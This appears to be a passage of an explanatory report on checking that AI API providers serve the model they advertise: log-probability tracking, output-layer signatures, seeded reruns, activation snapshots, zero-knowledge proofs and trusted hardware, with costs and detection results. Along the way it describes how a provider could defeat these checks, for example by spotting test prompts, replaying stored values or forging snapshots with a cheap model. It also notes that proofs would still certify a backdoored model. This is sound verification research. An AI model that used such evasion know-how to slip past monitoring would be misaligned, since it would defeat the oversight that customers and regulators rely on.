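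| A signed hardware report | A specific program and specific weights are running on the server | The chip maker and the program |

### Why one log-probability is worth many answers

Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 50% of the time, and tampering raises this to 51%. A verifier who sees only sampled answers needs about 15,000 of them to detect the change with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the endpoint returns log-probabilities, every query reveals the probability itself, and the log-probability of "yes" rises from −0.693 to −0.673. If numerical noise in the returned value has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 40 queries are enough.

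Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turn this into a monitoring method. The verifier sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities that the API lists for the likeliest tokens. After collecting two batches of ten queries at different times, the verifier averages each token's log-probability within each batch. If the averages for token *i* are $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$, and the lists contain *n* different tokens, the distance is

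$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i|.$$

If two tokens' averages move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.47 and −1.28, *S* is 0.055. A permutation test then shows whether that is unusually large.

The team made 58 altered versions of each of five small language models by fine-tuning, pruning and adding noise to the weights. The table compares log-probability tracking with two methods that use only text. The last column gives the smallest share of weights whose removal each method reliably detected (AUC of at least 0.9).

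| Method | Overall AUC | Cost per year | Smallest pruning detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 0.1% or less |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 | 6% |
| MMD two-sample test | 0.670 | $146 | 50% |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one query per prompt every hour, so a batch of ten takes ten hours to collect. The first two methods' AUCs differ by less than the margin of error, but tracking costs about 2,000 times less. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect, probably because it changes the weights much less. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

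Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1, meaning that the listed tokens' probabilities had changed by a typical factor of more than 2.7. The study would therefore have missed most of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory. The team couldn't confirm the changes it found. Two of the providers it contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details. The test doesn't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and one of the 37 was probably a change in how the endpoint converted tokens to text.

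### Withheld and falsified numbers

Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, and 164 of these (23%) returned log-probabilities. A provider can stop returning them at any time or make them more expensive to collect. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

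A provider can also falsify log-probabilities. It could recognise the prompt "x" and answer it with the original model, or replay stored values. It could also write the text with a cheap model and report the log-probabilities that the promised model gives to that text. A verifier could check, for example, whether tokens with a reported probability of 10% appear about 10% of the time, but this means counting sampled tokens again, which takes far more queries.

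Log-probabilities vary even when the provider serves the model it claims to. When Cai and colleagues ran the same weights with different software and on different chips, the log-probabilities differed within the first 20 tokens. They still consider log-probabilities the strongest of the software checks they studied, provided the API returns them and the verifier has a reference copy.

### The shape left by the output layer

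*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses log-probabilities to identify a model from a single position in its text. Just before computing its scores, a language model rescales its last vector of *d* internal values to a fixed length, which places the vector on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse in *d* dimensions, so every set of scores the model can produce lies on the ellipse. Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant, which the verifier can remove.

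As an example with *d* = 2, suppose the output layer triples the first value and doubles the second. If the rescaled values have length 1, the scores always satisfy

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_2}{2}\right)^2 = 1.$$

Scores of 1.8 and 1.6 fit the model, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Scores of 1.8 and 1.2 give 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so they must come from another model.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on open-weight models from four developers. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint before it.

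The ellipse would be very hard for an outsider to forge. The only known approach is to collect enough outputs to calculate the ellipse, which takes time proportional to the sixth power of *d*. The team did this for a tiny model with *d* = 64. A model with *d* = 4,096 would take about 70 billion times as long.

This protects against a reseller that doesn't have the promised model's weights. A provider that has the weights can run the model to produce genuine log-probabilities. The ellipse also depends only on the model's final steps, so tampering confined to earlier layers, such as the LoRA fine-tuning of attention layers in Chauvin and colleagues' tests, would leave it unchanged and go unnoticed.

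The check requires log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at one position, while commercial APIs return at most about 20. The verifier also needs the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check outputs without seeing the customer's prompt or the rest of the weights.

### Rerunning the model with the same seed

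*DiFR*, from November 2025, removes most of the randomness in sampling instead of measuring it. In its main version, Token-DiFR, the verifier needs the promised model's weights and an agreed seed. The check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a prompt, a seed and the sampling settings, and the provider returns its text.
2. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the returned text. Because the text already exists, one pass gives the scores at every position, typically at three to five times the speed of generating it.
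3. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the random noise that the provider's software should have added to the scores.
4. The verifier measures how far the provider's token falls below the token with the highest total, and averages this gap over many tokens.

If token *i* has score $\ell_i$ and noise $g_i$, and the provider returned token *t* at temperature *T*, the gap is

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

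Suppose "sunny", "cold" and "purple" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5. The totals are 2.3, 2.2 and −0.5, so the verifier expects "sunny". Rounding could explain the gap of 0.1 if the provider returned "cold", but almost certainly not the gap of 2.8 if it returned "purple". The verifier judges each token given the text the provider returned before it, so one swapped token doesn't affect how the rest are judged.

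Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, using several types of server as honest examples. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The figures are AUCs restricted to false-alarm rates below 1% and rescaled so that random guessing would give 0.5. The "cache" holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory.

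| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights in 4 bits | Cache in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Detecting 4-bit weights thus takes about 1,000 tokens, or a few long answers. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect because, more than 95% of the time, a slightly altered model still picks the same token the promised model would have picked.

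The method could not detect the temperature change here because the honest servers used different chips, and the rounding differences between them were large enough to mask it. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, the method detected the change within a few thousand tokens. On the other two models, it detected every change within a few thousand tokens, even with mixed hardware.

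These false-alarm rates apply only to servers like those in the honest set. Karvonen and colleagues left out of that set one honest Qwen3-30B-A3B setup that ran the same weights with Hugging Face's software. Its average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights (both averages leave out tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p setting excluded). A provider using that software could therefore fail the test without changing the weights.

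The seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, the verifier can calculate the average surprisal of the returned text, but a provider can adjust a compressed model's temperature to bring that average back to normal. In the team's tests, this adjustment reduced surprisal-based detection nearly to chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

A verifier can apply the check to ordinary requests after the answers arrive. Unlike a fingerprint, it needs no special prompts that the provider could recognise. But if only verifiers send seeds, the provider can recognise a test by the presence of a seed. The provider must also accept seeds and use a sampling procedure that the verifier can reproduce.

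At temperature 0, no seed is needed, so verifiers can already test many endpoints this way. Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this version of the test by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature 0.

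### Snapshots of internal values

When two models choose the same token, the text doesn't show any difference between them, but their internal values (activations) still differ slightly. In Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed snapshot of these values with its answer. Both sides use the same random matrix *P* to reduce thousands of values to perhaps eight. If the provider's activations are *a* and the verifier's are $\hat{a}$, the verifier measures

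$$\|Pa - P\hat{a}\|.$$

Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so a large difference between the full lists usually remains visible in the short ones.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly at false-alarm rates below 1%, and 16 tokens were enough for the 8-bit cache. The provider has to modify its software to save the snapshots, but it doesn't need to share a seed.

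*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier method of the same kind. The provider sends the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, encoded compactly as a polynomial. Ong and colleagues report that it detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with no errors in their tests. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation, so they trained a classifier for each method to compare the information in the snapshots. Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 for Llama 3.1 8B, and TOPLOC needed 0.63. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mismatched chips, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes respectively.

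Both methods show that the promised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with a cheap model, then run the promised model over the finished text to produce genuine snapshots. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the reason to cheat, since the provider still has to run the expensive model, but some incentive may remain because processing finished text is faster than generating it. If that pass costs a quarter as much as generation and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the promised one, the forgery costs about 35% as much as the honest service. Also checking the tokens against a seed would expose the forgery.

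### Proofs of the computation

All the methods so far compare the endpoint with a reference. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to rerun the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string similar to a hash that fixes the weights in advance. For each answer, it then proves that

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where *y* is the answer, *F* the model's calculation, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the random seed. Unlike a bare hash, this proof ties the string to a particular answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

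A verifier can check a large matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that *C* is the product of matrices *A* and *B*. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *v* and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, which also work for a verifier who has only the commitment.

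These systems prove statements about whole numbers, but language models normally use rounded decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a whole-number version that fixes every rounding and sampling decision, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. A customer who pays for the 16-bit model therefore gets a proof about a slightly different model.

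Proving has become much faster. The table compares several systems, although they differ in hardware and in how much of an answer they prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the time for zkLLM, a system from 2024, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives the time for GPT-2. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, come from Solberg.

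| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds for one pass |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for 16 tokens, on a CPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |

Another company, Attestable, reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 chip, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That is faster than Sable's 44 tokens per second for a model of similar size.

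Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. The proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and where the answer stops. But it is 135 MiB and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models for now.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which aims to let a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Its proofs hide the weights and are about 19 MB each. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg points out that by default a proof covers only one greedily chosen token. Another option covers every token of a stored reply but holds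 the tokens to a looser standard than greedy decoding. Neither checks random sampling.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove answers generated by unmodified commercial software, including its random sampling. A proof for a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model took 450 seconds on a GPU. Part of the argument that the proofs hide the model's weights is unfinished.

A provider can prove just a sample of its answers. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computation as generating it, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 5% to the provider's total computation. If the verifier demands proofs only after receiving the answers, as in *IMMACULATE*, a provider that uses a substitute model for 10% of requests can't prove those answers. Checking 29 randomly chosen requests then gives a 95% chance of catching it.

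Schemes that need less computation give weaker assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values, which takes about 6 milliseconds for Llama 2 7B. The provider then reveals only the values and weights along one path through the network. The verifier can check that path in about 12 milliseconds but does not check the rest of the calculation.

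### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory private and unaltered, even from the owner of the machine. Recent Nvidia graphics chips have this feature, as do some Intel and AMD processors. Cai and colleagues describe how to build an API endpoint with it:

1. The main processor starts an isolated virtual machine and measures its core software, which means recording a hash of it.
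2. That software checks the disk containing the inference program, then opens an encrypted connection to the graphics chip.
3. The inference program hashes the model's weights as it loads them and checks that the model's name always goes with the same hash.
4. The program creates an encryption key inside the isolated machine, and the processor signs a report containing the measurements.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published program, and connects using the program's key.

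The last step links the hardware report to the answers through a private key that only the measured program holds, so the provider can't read or replace answers on their way to the customer. The program must be open source so that outsiders can confirm what it does, but the weights can stay secret. Anyone can calculate the expected hash of an open-weight model. For a closed model, customers can confirm only that the hash stays the same, unless the developer or an evaluator publishes the correct one.

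Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 3 8B on a single H100 chip.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Normal server | Secure server | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

On a busy server, the provider loses about 3% of its output, whereas a cryptographic proof has a 41- to 95-fold overhead. These figures are for a small model on one chip, and the overhead might differ for a model spread over several chips.

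In exchange for the lower overhead, the customer has to trust the manufacturer. Someone who obtained its signing keys or found a flaw in the isolation could forge convincing reports for any model. The provider also has physical access to the machine, and noze notes that the H100's protection doesn't extend to sophisticated physical attacks. A flaw in the inference program could also undermine the check, because the report shows only which program is running.

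Companies have other reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that can decrypt data only after passing a check that they are trustworthy, which would protect the company's weights and its customers' prompts. To verify the model as well, customers would need a report that includes a hash of the weights.

### A verified model can still be a bad one

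A behavioural test infers the weights from a sample of answers, so a changed model can still pass if the change rarely affects those answers. A proof covers the calculation behind a particular answer, so it can show which weights produced that answer. In Sable, the calculated chance that a false proof passes is about one in $10^{31}$, assuming the cryptography and software are sound.

Proofs and hardware reports don't show whether a model's weights are safe. If a developer commits to a model that contains a backdoor, every proof will correctly confirm that the backdoored model produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis split any safety claim into two parts: that someone tested a model and found it safe, and that the model now answering is the one they tested. Proofs and hardware reports support only the second part.

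In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States responded. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Proofs attached to the outputs could have identified both versions, but regulators would still have had to test whether the new one was safe.

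The weights are also only part of a service. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A check of the weights alone would have passed each time, so the proof or hardware report has to cover the system prompt too.
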